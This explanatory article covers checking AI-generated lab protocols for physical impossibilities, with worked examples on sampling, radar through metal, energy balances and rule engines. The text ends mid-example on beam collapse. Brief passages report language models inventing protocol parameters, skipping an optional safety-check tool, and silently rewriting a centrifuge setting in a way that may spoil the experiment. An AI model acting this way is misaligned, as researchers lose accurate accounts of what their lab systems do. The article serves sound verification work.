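# Checking AI-written research plans for physical impossibilities before experiments are run

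## What makes a research plan physically impossible

A research plan describes what researchers will measure or make, and how. A protocol is a plan detailed enough to carry out step by step. A plan is physically impossible when a law of nature, a limit on measurement or a limit of the equipment named in the plan prevents anyone from meeting one of its requirements. Laboratories have always had to catch such plans before using time and material on them. They now also receive plans from language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text on request.

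Suppose a plan calls for surface electromyography, which records a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The signal has components up to 500 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and the plan sets the recorder to 500 samples a second "to save power". This setting ruins the recording, though it looks sensible to a reader without training in signal processing. *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models notice faults in biomedical protocols, opens with a version of this case in which a language model gives the advice.

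### The sampling theorem at work

A digital recorder stores the value of a wave at evenly spaced moments and nothing in between. The sampling theorem states how close together those moments must lie. If a signal has no component above a frequency B, then samples at a rate f_s determine it completely, provided that

f_s > 2B.

For B = 500 Hz, the plan needs more than 1,000 samples a second. Some texts, including *Digital Signal Processing for Beam Instrumentation* (2026), write "at least 2B", but the strict inequality is safer because two samples per cycle can fall on a sine wave's zero crossings every time, making every sample zero. In practice, people sample faster than the minimum. *Analysis and Biophysics of Surface EMG for Physiotherapists and Kinesiologists* puts the highest component of the muscle signal at about 450–500 Hz, gives 1,000 samples a second as the usual minimum and recommends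 going well above it, for example to 2,000.

At 500 samples a second the recorder represents correctly only what lies below 250 Hz. A component at a frequency f between 250 and 500 Hz turns up at the mirror frequency f_s − f, as *Time-domain and Frequency-domain Signals and their Analysis* (2020) explains, so a 400 Hz component appears as 100 Hz. The arithmetic is short. Sample number n falls at n/500 seconds, and at that moment a 400 Hz cosine has the value

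cos(2π · 400 · n/500) = cos(2πn − 2π · 100 · n/500) = cos(2π · 100 · n/500),

because n whole turns make no difference to a cosine. The last expression is what a 100 Hz cosine would have given. Both waves leave the numbers 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 in the file, over and over. The 500 Hz component fares worse still: the recorder catches it once per cycle, always at the same point, and stores a constant.

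Engineers call this effect aliasing, and no later processing can undo it, because both waves produce the same stored numbers. If the muscle also produced activity at 100 Hz, the file contains the sum of the two signals. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, prevents aliasing only if it acts before sampling. A filter set at 250 Hz would do this, but it would also remove the upper half of the band the plan was meant to capture.

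The 2B rule assumes that only the signal's highest frequency is known. A signal that is also known to have no content below a certain frequency can sometimes be sampled more slowly. For example, a radio signal confined to 100–102 MHz needs only about 4 million samples a second, rather than the 204 million given by the rule. Muscle signals allow almost no reduction, because activity spread over 20–500 Hz still needs at least 960 samples a second on average.

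### Three kinds of obstacle

Better equipment cannot get around a law of nature. Liu and colleagues describe a faulty plan that places a 77 GHz radar, meant to sense a person's breathing and heartbeat, behind a 5 mm aluminium plate described in the plan as "shielding". At that frequency, a wave's field falls to 37 per cent of its strength over roughly 0.3 micrometres of aluminium, and the plate is about 17,000 times as thick. A better radar would not help, because the plate blocks the signal and has to be moved.

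A measurement limit bounds what any instrument of a given kind can resolve or record. The sampling theorem sets one such limit, which applies to every device that takes evenly spaced samples of a wide-band signal, regardless of price. The remedy is to use a different setting.

An apparatus limit comes from the equipment in the plan. *High-Performance Surface Electromyography Armband Design for Gesture Recognition* compares two armbands that record muscle signals. The Myo armband takes 200 samples a second and covers 5–100 Hz, while the 3DC armband takes 1,000 samples a second and covers 20–500 Hz. A plan to record muscle activity up to 400 Hz is impossible with the Myo but, on these figures, possible with the 3DC.

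A device may deliver a lower sampling rate in an experiment than its data sheet states. Shinde, Shete and Mehendale (2026), in *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, connected three muscle sensors to one small controller board that takes 1,000 readings a second in total. The board reads the sensors in turn, so it samples each one 333.3 times a second, and any signal above 166.7 Hz is aliased. The original submission gave the sampling rate as 1 kHz, which the published version corrects.

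The same study also shows why a checker has to first identify what the plan is meant to achieve. A classifier used these aliased recordings to tell three hand gestures apart with 80.2 per cent accuracy, on people whose data it had not seen in training. Two of its four signal features measure amplitude, which aliasing disturbs comparatively little; it has more effect on the other two, which depend on the change from one sample to the next. So a plan to distinguish three gestures with this apparatus is workable, but a plan to measure the muscle's spectrum up to 400 Hz with the same apparatus and settings is impossible.

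### Bad plans that physics allows

Many poor research plans are physically possible. Some are methodologically unsound, meaning that the experiment can be run but its result cannot support the conclusion. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the journalist 张 (2026) describes an example from Google's laboratory agents, which plan experiments and run them on a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system mistook a molecule for an improvement until a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. A check for physical impossibility would have given no reason to stop the round that produced this false hit.

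Other plans test a hypothesis that is probably false. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs as candidates against liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, but neither showed any benefit in tests on live human liver cells, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). The tests still served their purpose. Rejecting them in advance because the drugs seemed unlikely to work would have meant judging the hypothesis, which is much less certain than checking for physical impossibility.

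Safety is separate from physical possibility, but benchmarks do not always distinguish them. One protocol in the collection of Liu and colleagues validates a blood-pressure sensor against an arterial catheter in healthy volunteers exercising on a bicycle. A hospital could physically do this, but it would have no clinical reason to, and an ethics committee should refuse. Liu and colleagues still label the protocol "fatal", because their label covers clinical and safety conditions as well as physical ones. They use "minor" for plans that are possible but show poor engineering judgement. Of the 377 fatal protocols in their expert-curated set, 33 are included because they are clinically unsafe. Anyone who wants to know how well a check detects physical impossibility should therefore look at the results by category, where the benchmark gives them.

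### Why AI-written plans raise the question

One reason is the number of ideas. Google DeepMind argues that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps using software tools, have made ideas abundant and easy to produce, while tests remain physical, slow and expensive. Checking lags behind even in computational research, which needs no laboratory and should be the easiest to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed systems that mostly do this kind of research. Of the 24 that can be run, 83 per cent came with published code, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds or execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

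Fluency is probably the more dangerous problem. When a person writes a protocol with the right filter, reference instrument and statistics, a reviewer can reasonably guess that the author also knows how to choose a sampling rate. That inference is weak for a language model, which can reproduce the form of a good protocol without checking that its parts fit together. Liu and colleagues point out that many of their faulty protocols use real devices, standard operations and plausible values. The fault is in how these are combined, so a reviewer who approves each line separately will miss it.

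A plan may also have no reviewer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes agentic systems that only carry out research on a computer from self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse physical experiments themselves. The physical kind is becoming more common. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how researchers at OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks had a model design and revise biology experiments in a robot-run laboratory. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that a group at Chalmers University of Technology built a closed loop for research on yeast. King is the senior author of the yeast study and enthusiastic about the field, but warns that such systems could automate error and connect reasoning directly to dangerous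 physical actions. Mistakes in physical experiments are more serious than mistakes in text. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI that acts in laboratories, stresses that experiments use up finite material and often cannot be reversed.

### What a check can establish

Checking a plan for physical impossibility always means looking for a necessary condition that the plan violates. The muscle plan can work only if its sampling rate exceeds 1,000 Hz, and its rate is 500 Hz, so it cannot work. One such violation is enough to rule out the plan, however good its other forty steps are.

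Passing a test does not show that a plan can work. Raising the sampling rate to 2,000 Hz lets the plan pass the sampling test, but it may still place the electrodes on the biceps to detect fine finger movements, which muscles in the forearm produce. Even with the electrodes moved, the amplifier may be too noisy. A checker can only test conditions that somebody has thought of, so if a plan passes them all, the checker should report "no violation found" and leave it to the experiment to show whether the plan works.

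A pass is also only as reliable as the figures it is based on. A reader who checked the original submission of Shinde and colleagues against the usual minimum for muscle signals would have seen "1 kHz" and accepted it. A refutation also depends on premises. The case against the 500 Hz plan assumes that the signal reaches 500 Hz and that the plan needs the upper half of the signal's range. But a refutation's premises are few and explicit, unlike those of a pass, so anyone who doubts one can check it.

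The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a sequence of conjectures and refutations, and Google DeepMind uses the phrase for the gap between ideas that are easy to produce and tests that are expensive to run. A feasibility check refutes only the proposed test, not the hypothesis behind it. The question about the muscle that the 500 Hz plan was meant to answer remains open, and a plan with a faster recorder may answer it.

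### Counting the errors

A check can let an impossible plan through (a miss) or flag a workable plan as faulty (a false alarm). The counts below are invented, for a check of 100 plans, 20 of which are impossible.

| | Check flags the plan | Check passes the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible plans | 16 | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Workable plans | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

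Recall is the share of impossible plans that the check catches, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of workable plans that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged plans that are impossible, here 16 of 24, or 67 per cent.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, comes to 88 per cent and says little. A check that passed every plan without reading it would reach 80 per cent on the same hundred. Macro-F1 guards against this. For each class one first computes an F1 score,

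F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low whenever either ingredient is low. For the impossible plans F1 is 72.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. For the workable plans, with a precision of 72/76 and a recall of 72/80, it is 92.3. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 82.5, so the rare class weighs as much as the common one. The check that passes everything scores 0 on the impossible plans and 88.9 on the workable ones, which makes a macro-F1 of 44.4.

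A check's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, depends heavily on how common impossible plans are, and test collections usually contain far more of them than a laboratory should expect to receive. If 20 of 1,000 plans are impossible, a check with 80 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate catches 16 of them but also flags 98 workable plans, so its precision is only 14 per cent.

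Liu and colleagues use three labels, "valid", "minor" and "fatal", instead of two. They count a fatal protocol that a model labels "minor" as a miss, and a valid protocol that it labels "minor" as a false alarm, even though the model has reported some fault in both cases. Fatal protocols make up 55.2 per cent of their expert-curated set, so a program that labelled every protocol "fatal" would have perfect recall, 55.2 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 23.7.

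## Writing out the plan and checking its numbers

A protocol is usually prose, with the equipment in one section, its placement in another and the promised accuracy in a third. To catch faults that show up only when these sections are compared, a reviewer can list the numbers together and do some arithmetic, most of it at the level of a first-year physics course.

### Taking the plan apart

1. List every quantity with its unit and the section it comes from. Words such as "overnight" and "room temperature" count as quantities.
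2. Trace the signal from its source to the detector. Write down everything it passes through on the way, including objects that the plan mentions for some other reason.
3. Trace the energy from the supply to the places where it leaves the apparatus, usually as heat. Do the same for any material the plan uses up.
4. Write down the reference measurement, meaning the trusted instrument against which the plan will judge its results, and the accuracy it promises.
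5. Mark what the plan leaves unsaid. Enter "not stated" and resist supplying a likely value.

The last step is harder than it looks because experienced readers fill gaps without noticing, and a language model may do the same. Xu and colleagues warn that a model controlling laboratory equipment can invent a parameter that isn't in the protocol. If a model does the listing, it helps to have it quote the protocol for each entry, so that a person can search for the quoted words.

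It also helps if whoever makes the list did not write the plan. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation code with the equations it was meant to solve. When the comparison relied on a model's own reading of the request, errors in that reading could carry over into the repaired code.

### A radar protocol with a plate in the path

Liu and colleagues print in full the *PHYSDOX* protocol that puts a plate in front of a radar, and it makes a good exercise. The plan uses three radars at different frequencies. Each radar sends out a wave whose frequency sweeps upwards again and again (one sweep is a chirp) and records the echo from the chest. When the chest moves by a distance d, the phase of the echo shifts by

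Δφ = 4πd/λ,

where λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so a movement of 1 mm turns the phase through about half a cycle. The method itself is sound. Written out, the plan looks like this:

| Item | Entry in the plan | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Radar bands | 24.00–24.25, 57–64 and 76–81 GHz | Equipment |
| Distance from radar to subject | 1.5 m | Placement |
| Object between them | "the 5 mm plate" | Placement |
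| Plates available | "a metal plate", listed after wires and pliers | Equipment |
| Purpose of the plate | apparently "electromagnetic shielding" | Safety |
| Width of the plate | not stated | |
| Chirps per second | not stated | |
| Removal of fixed echoes | subtract a 200-chirp moving average | Processing |
| Breathing band | 0.1–0.5 Hz (6–30 breaths a minute) | Processing |
| Heart band | 0.8–2.0 Hz (48–120 beats a minute) | Processing |
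| Analysis window | 30 s | Acquisition |
| Reference | electrocardiogram and breathing belt | Equipment |
| Promised mean error at 77 GHz | under 2 beats and 0.5 breaths a minute | Processing |

The signal travels from the transmitter through air, the plate, and air again to the chest, then returns by the same route, so it must pass through the plate twice. A reader of the placement section alone learns only that the plate is 5 mm thick, and could assume it is plastic. The equipment section lists the plate as metal but doesn't give its position. The protocol never uses the word "aluminium", which comes from the benchmark authors' own account of the case.

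### How far the wave gets into the metal

A wave that enters a conductor drives currents, and these use up its energy. Inside the metal the electric field E obeys

∂²E/∂x² = μσ ∂E/∂t,

where x is the depth, σ the conductivity and μ the magnetic permeability. For a field that oscillates as e^(iωt), with ω = 2πf, the right-hand side becomes iωμσE. The solution that dies away with depth is

E(x) = E₀ e^(−(1+i)x/δ), with δ = √(2/(ωμσ)) = √(ρ/(πfμ)),

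because (1+i)² = 2i. Here ρ = 1/σ is the resistivity, and δ is the skin depth, over which the field falls to 1/e, or 37 per cent. Aluminium has a resistivity of about 2.65 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres and practically the permeability of empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre. At 77 GHz this gives

δ = √(2.65 × 10⁻⁸ / (π × 7.7 × 10¹⁰ × 4π × 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 2.95 × 10⁻⁷ m,

or about 0.3 micrometres. The starting equation holds only for good conductors, in which the conduction current far exceeds the displacement current. In aluminium at this frequency it does so by a factor of about nine million.

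The plate is 5 mm thick, or about 17,000 skin depths. The wave loses 8.7 decibels per skin depth, so one crossing would weaken it by about 147,000 decibels, whereas a radar receiver can tolerate a loss of perhaps 100 to 200 decibels over the whole trip. Even kitchen foil 16 micrometres thick would weaken the wave by 470 decibels. Most of the wave reflects off the surface without entering the metal, so the radar records a strong, steady echo from the plate. Liu and colleagues point out that no filtering afterwards can recover a chest-movement signal that never reached the receiver.

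The missing details matter little, because the verdict holds for any ordinary metal and for all three radars. Stainless steel has roughly 26 times the resistivity of aluminium, which makes the skin depth five times as large, but the plate is still more than 3,000 skin depths thick. For the 24 GHz radar, an aluminium plate is about 9,400 skin depths thick. The verdict does depend on the plate being metal, since 5 mm of acrylic would let most of the wave through. It also depends on the plate covering the beam, which the plan never states but the word "shielding" suggests.

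If the researchers want to measure through an obstacle, moving the plate is not an option. Liu and colleagues suggest that they instead choose a material that radio waves penetrate, measure how much it absorbs and reflects, and confirm that the received signal contains the subject's movement.

Some smaller questions about the list would remain even without the plate. A 30-second recording separates frequencies 1/30 Hz apart, which is 2 breaths a minute. If the software picks the highest point of the spectrum, its error ranges from 0 to 1 breath a minute and averages 0.5, but the error promised in the plan is less than 0.5. Welch's method, the method named in the plan, normally cuts the recording into shorter pieces, which makes the spacing coarser still. Interpolating between the points can reduce the error for a clean, regular rhythm, so this is a question for the author rather than proof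 of impossibility.

The plan doesn't state the chirp rate, which determines what subtracting the 200-chirp average removes. At 20 chirps a second, the average spans 10 seconds, and subtracting it removes mainly the fixed echoes. At 1,000 chirps a second, it spans a fifth of a second and follows the breathing closely, so subtracting it would remove most of the breathing signal as well. The heart band would also exclude the heartbeat of a fit subject with a resting pulse of 45 beats per minute.

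### Quick checks with a formula each

The first check needs no knowledge of the experiment. Both sides of an equation must have the same dimension, and so must any two terms that it adds. *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (2023), which builds the rule into a program for computer-checked proofs, represents a dimension as a vector with one exponent for each base quantity. Multiplying two quantities adds their vectors, and dividing subtracts them. Taking the base units in the order metre, kilogram, second, ampere, the ingredients of the skin depth are

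ρ: (3, 1, −3, −2)
f: (0, 0, −1, 0)
μ: (1, 1, −2, −2)

and ρ/(fμ) comes to (2, 0, 0, 0), an area. Its square root is a length, as it should be. Someone who misremembered the formula and put f on top would get (2, 0, −2, 0), whose root is a speed.

Dimensional errors in plans usually appear as a setting in the wrong kind of unit, such as a laser power of "5 mJ". A millijoule measures energy, so the plan also needs a pulse rate. At 10 pulses a second, 5 mJ per pulse gives an average power of 50 milliwatts. A dimensional check cannot detect a missing factor of 2 or π, and it does not distinguish torque from energy, or hertz from beats per minute, which differ by a factor of 60. Software that allows only whole-number exponents, like the standard dimension type in the Isabelle work, also cannot represent amplifier noise in volts per square root of a hertz.

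**Mass and energy.** What goes in must come out or stay inside:

input = output + increase in store.

Suppose a plan heats 2 litres of water from 20 to 80 °C in five minutes on a 500-watt hotplate. The water needs 2 kg × 4.18 kJ/(kg·K) × 60 K, or about 500 kJ, but the hotplate supplies only 500 W × 300 s = 150 kJ in that time. Even with no heat loss, the heating would take almost 17 minutes. Battery life can be checked in a similar way. A wearable sensor with a 100 mAh cell at 3.7 volts stores 0.37 watt-hours, so if it draws 50 milliwatts it runs for 7.4 hours and can't complete a planned 24-hour recording.

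Mass balances show when a predicted yield is too high. Heating 10 g of calcium carbonate drives off carbon dioxide and leaves at most 5.6 g of calcium oxide, so a predicted yield of 7 g must be wrong. Mass balances also reveal bookkeeping errors, such as preparing too little of a solution. Filling 96 wells with 100 microlitres each takes 9.6 ml, so 8 ml would fill only 80 of them.

**Carnot efficiency.** An engine that takes heat from a source at temperature T_hot and rejects it at T_cold can turn at most the fraction

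η = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

of that heat into work, with both temperatures in kelvin. For a source at 80 °C and a sink at 20 °C this is 1 − 293/353, or 17 per cent. A plan for a waste-heat generator with 25 per cent efficiency between these temperatures is impossible, whatever the working fluid. Putting in Celsius by mistake gives 75 per cent, which would let nearly anything through.

The formula assumes that the source stays at 80 °C. If the plan draws its heat from a tank of hot water, the water cools as the engine runs, and the later heat is worth less. Adding up the work as the tank falls from T_hot to T_cold gives a limit of

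η = 1 − T_cold ln(T_hot/T_cold)/(T_hot − T_cold),

which is 9 per cent here. So a promised 12 per cent passes the usual check and fails the one that fits the apparatus. Carnot's limit also applies only to heat engines. A fuel cell turns chemical energy into electricity directly and has a different limit.

**Converter resolution.** An analogue-to-digital converter with N bits divides its voltage range into 2^N steps:

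step = range/2^N.

An 8-bit analog-to-digital converter with a 3.3-volt range has a step of 3.3 V/256, or about 13 millivolts. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, has an amplitude of tens of microvolts. A 50-microvolt signal is about 1/260 of a step, so the recorded file would normally show a constant value. Liu and colleagues use an EEG recorded with such a converter and no amplifier as an example of a fatal fault. An amplifier with a gain of 10,000 would raise the signal to half a volt, or about 39 steps.

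Adding bits to a converter improves its resolution less than the formula predicts, because the converter's own noise hides the smallest voltage changes. A 24-bit converter has nominal steps of 0.2 microvolts over the same range, but if only 19 bits are effective, the usable step is 6.3 microvolts. A checker should therefore ask for the effective number of bits at the planned sampling rate.

**Photon shot noise.** Ordinary light arrives in photons at random moments. If a detector counts N of them on average, the count varies by about √N from one run to the next, so the relative error is

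√N/N = 1/√N.

A precision of 0.1 per cent requires 1/√N = 0.001, where N is the number of detected photons, so N must be a million. If the sensor registers only half of the photons that reach it, two million must arrive. At 10,000 detections a second, each data point takes 100 seconds. Improving the precision tenfold requires a hundred times as many photons.

This check often rules out plans that involve very small samples. Suppose a dye molecule emits a million photons before the light destroys it, and the microscope detects a tenth of them. The molecule's brightness can then be measured to 1/√100,000, or 0.3 per cent, at best, so a plan to reach 0.1 per cent needs more molecules. If half the counts are background light, reaching 0.1 per cent takes two million detected signal photons instead of one million, even when the background level is known exactly.

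People have found ways around some of these limits under special conditions, so a checker should write down the assumptions next to each result.

### What software can take over

Dimensional checks are the easiest to automate. *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (2023) cites several libraries for this, including Pint and astropy's units package for Python. Such libraries keep each number's unit attached throughout a calculation and stop the program with an error if someone adds volts to seconds.

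A person still has to attach units to the quantities. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) describes a tool that checks scientific programs and concludes that the work can be only partly automatic, because it requires knowing what the programmer meant, and documentation is often incomplete. In one 693-line file of an atmospheric model, 28 manual annotations were enough for the tool to report inconsistent units in several instances of an equation. The inconsistency came from an undocumented conversion rather than an outright bug. Such a flag would count as a false alarm in a tally, but it would still be useful to a later user of the code.

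Leaving the units to a language model is risky because its comparisons can be wrong when a planned value is close to a physical limit, which is where a feasibility check needs them to be right. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven open models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the quantities were far apart, but accuracy fell sharply when they were within a factor of about 1.6. A mixture of separate cues (which number is larger, which unit is larger) explained the models' answers better than conversion to a common unit did.

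Conversion errors can also be large. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a Mistral model gave 301 wrong answers on unit conversions, and 265 of them were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted unit errors into models' reasoning and found that the models often failed to point them out. GPT-4o mini, for example, built on a wrong intermediate value and reported 9,600 seconds as its answer. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly unaffected, and the strongest current models probably make few such errors. Still, there is little reason to leave conversions to a model of any size, because a line of code can do them without these errors.

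The next checks are range rules, which compare each setting with a stored limit for the instrument. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *PHYSDOX*) describes a laboratory planning system with a register of limits for 22 instruments that handle liquids, control temperature or spin samples. Its rule engine gives each operation a 1 for every limit it meets and a 0 for every limit it breaks, then multiplies the results, so a single violation makes the product zero and blocks execution. In one example, a model generates a command to spin a sample at 25,000 g on a rotor limited to 15,000 g. The engine stops the command and the system rewrites it to 15,000 g.

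The rewritten command is safe for the centrifuge, but it may ruin the experiment. Settling time is inversely proportional to acceleration, so a 30-minute spin at 25,000 g must run for 50 minutes at 15,000 g. If the system changes only the speed, some material stays in suspension. The system should return such a plan with the conflict marked, unless its range rule also accounts for the purpose of the spin.

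The BioProAgent results also show that code can satisfy such rules and still be wrong. When asked directly for machine code, GPT-4o met 99.5 per cent of the limits but got only 29.5 per cent of the parameters right. The paper explains that models without tools write simple, cautious code. A standard agent with the rule engine as an optional tool met only 21 per cent of the limits, because it often failed to call the engine. The full system, in which the check is compulsory, met 95.6 per cent and got 61 per cent of the parameters right. The same rule engine steers the system and calculates the compliance score, so the score misses violations of any limit that is not in the register. The paper therefore guarantees safety only if the register is complete and the plan's wording is matched to the correct devices.

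Some rules check the form of the plan. *LabBuilder* (2026), which designs laboratory layouts from generated protocols, first confirms that every item is in its database, that every step has the required fields and that each operation takes place in a permitted location. Such rules can catch an undefined buffer or a step without a temperature. The radar protocol would probably satisfy them, since it has all its sections and its plate is on the equipment list.

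*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) grades models' solutions to engineering problems from 0 to 10. One check is whether the solution breaks a fundamental physical law, for example by exceeding Carnot efficiency, letting more fluid out than in, or reaching a negative absolute temperature. The check is sensible, but failing it only multiplies the final score by 0.9, so a solution that would otherwise score 9 still gets 8.1. The penalty for wordiness can be much larger, at up to 50 per cent.

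The same error can also lose points elsewhere in the scheme. A step with inconsistent dimensions gets at most 2 points out of 10, and the final-answer stage has its own deduction for impossible results. Partial credit is reasonable for grading reasoning but wrong for screening plans, because one violated condition is enough to stop the experiment. Anyone who uses a published rubric as a filter should replace the 0.9 with a zero, as BioProAgent does for its equipment limits.

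*Rules to Tools* (2026) compared giving a model written rules with giving it the same rules as executable checks while it revised scientific code. The model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completely repaired 26 of 30 programs with the written rules and 29 of 30 with the checks. On another set of tasks, it scored 13 out of 24 either way. On code that solves differential equations, it scored 23 out of 24 with the written rules and 24 with the checks, and it used 31 per cent fewer output tokens (the units of text that a model writes) with the checks. The gain in repairs was small and uneven, and the study did not record how long the checks took to write. The better argument for turning rules into programs is probably that a program gives the same result every time and that others can read it.

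### What gets past the rules

A rule that compares a number with a limit can't work if the plan doesn't give the number. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how systems handle missing values and other faults by damaging 2,000 sound biological protocols, 500 in each of four ways. In one group they made values vague, such as by changing "500 µL of PBS" (a salt solution) to "an appropriate amount of buffer". Their own system first diagnoses and repairs a protocol, then converts it into a graph of standard actions with standard units. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each system identified the type of fault, followed by the quality of its repair from 0 to 100.

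| Planted fault | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler, with notes from earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter or reagent | 79.4 / 61.2 | 85.6 / 63.9 |
| Essential step deleted | 78.4 / 38.9 | 93.8 / 44.4 |
| Two distant steps disagree | 54.4 / 56.2 | 66.8 / 72.4 |
| Value or operation made vague | 47.4 / 25.3 | 64.2 / 35.3 |

Vague values are the hardest faults to identify and repair. The low repair scores are partly unavoidable, since a system can't infer 500 microlitres from "an appropriate amount". Li and colleagues designed their system to leave such cases for a person to clarify when the protocol offers no evidence of the intended value, which is the right response even if it scores badly. Every test protocol contained exactly one fault, so the figures don't measure how often these systems would report a fault in a sound protocol.

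When a plan omits a value, the checker can sometimes still test it by inserting the value most favourable to the plan. If the plan fails even then, it fails whatever value the author intended. The radar plan failed this way, although nobody knew which metal the plate was made of. If a plan passes with one plausible value and fails with another, as with the chirp rate, the checker should withhold the verdict and ask the author which value was intended. Software needs a third output for this case, besides pass and fail.

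Other quantities are only implied by the wording. A "handheld" device has a weight limit and a battery, and a subject who "cycles gently" produces movement that will disturb the electrodes. *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system that searches for scaling laws, includes a test of how well language models identify such quantities. The models identify the quantities in ten physical problems and assign each its exponents in base units, then repeat the task with the name of one quantity replaced by a description or a defining relation. A keyword search would miss a quantity described this way. A second model checks the assignments against stored records of physical quantities, which is better than trusting the first reading.

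One could instead require the plan's author to state everything openly. In *SciIF*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 334 university-level science problems with requirements such as declaring the units and checking them. They scored the answers with fixed rules where possible and two model judges otherwise. Both judges had to agree, and neither could infer a check that the answer did not show. Under the strict standard, the best model on units, GPT-5.1, met the requirement in 45.8 per cent of cases. The best at stating the range in which a method applies, GPT-5.2, did so in 32.7 per cent. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may follow such requirements more often, but a laboratory that asks for a table of quantities should still check that the plan includes one.

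The third kind of failure is the most awkward to check for, because every entry is present and correct. The radar and the plate are both fine, but their arrangement is impossible. A rule engine that tests each operation against the limits of its own device, as BioProAgent's does for physical settings, has no rule for how two items combine. It would also approve a plan to spin a tube past the 6,000 g at which it cracks, if the rotor is rated for 15,000 g. The rule checker that Liu and colleagues supplied to models in *PHYSDOX* covers only some of the calculable limits, and they note that noise floors, temperature limits and delays often need a person's judgement of the context.

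Writing a rule for every pair of parts soon becomes impractical, since 20 parts make 190 pairs. Tracing the signal takes less work because a chain of 20 parts has only 19 connections. At each connection, the checker looks at whether one part's output suits the next part's input in size, frequency range, timing and, for materials, temperature and chemistry. This would have caught the problem with the plate, but it can miss faults between parts that are not neighbours.

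Writing out the plan and checking its numbers also catches faults that a repair introduces. The EEG plan above needed an amplifier with a gain of 10,000 to suit its 8-bit converter. But electrodes on skin also produce a constant voltage that can easily reach 10 millivolts. Multiplied by 10,000, that would be 100 volts, so an amplifier running on 3.3 volts would stick at one end of its range and record nothing. The electrode, amplifier and converter are each within their limits, but the plan needs a filter that removes the constant voltage before most of the amplification. A filter placed after the amplifier would look the same on an equipment list but would not help.

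## Proving that a specification cannot be met

Calculating a skin depth or a battery's running time tests one design, but many plans specify only a result and expect a computer search to find a structure that achieves it. For example, a plan might call for an optical chip a few wavelengths wide that splits light evenly into nine directions. To reject such a plan, a checker has to show that no structure could work.

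An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a specification cannot be met. *Inferring Structure via Duality for Photonic Inverse Design* (2025) describes a search for structures that draw as much power as possible from a nearby light source. For areas larger than ten square wavelengths, a search guided by a theoretical limit did roughly ten times as well as the usual search from random starting points. A laboratory that had run only the usual search might have wrongly declared a target of five times its best result impossible.

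A certificate of impossibility is a calculation or proof that anyone can recheck, showing that no design meets the specification under stated assumptions. It needs:

1. the specification as a number, for example "at least 21,000 revolutions a minute";
2. the designs it covers, with the assumptions about material, geometry and physics;
3. a limit proved from the side that matters (to reject a load, one needs a load that the structure certainly cannot carry, and the highest load anyone has achieved is no use for this);
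4. the evidence for the limit, in a form that another person can check without repeating the work that found it;
5. the margin, meaning how far in per cent the requested value lies beyond the limit, next to the uncertainty of the inputs.

### A load that a beam cannot carry

Even a single, fully specified beam involves infinitely many cases, because the forces inside it can be distributed in infinitely many ways. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) wanted to test whether language models would reject overloaded beams, so they needed beams that were certain to be overloaded. They used a standard structural engineering method that bounds the load limit from above and below.

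If a steel beam bends far enough, its whole cross-section yields at one place. The bending moment there cannot exceed a fixed value, the plastic moment M_p, and the beam rotates there like a stiff hinge. With enough of these hinges, the beam becomes a mechanism and collapses.

Take a beam 4 m long with M_p = 100 kN·m. Its left end is fixed in a wall, its right end rests on a support, and a load F presses on the middle. Suppose that hinges form at the wall and 2.4 m from it. If the left part turns through a small angle θ, the load sinks by 2θ metres and the hinge by 2.4θ. The right part, 1.6 m long, then turns through 1.5θ, so the beam bends by 2.5θ at the hinge. The load does work F · 2θ, while the two hinges can absorb at most

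100 · (θ + 2.5θ) = 350θ.

A load above 175 kN supplies more energy than the hinges can absorb, so the beam cannot hold it. Any guess about where the hinges form gives a valid upper bound on the load, and a better guess gives a lower bound. With the second hinge under the load, the hinges absorb 300θ and the upper bound drops to 150 kN.

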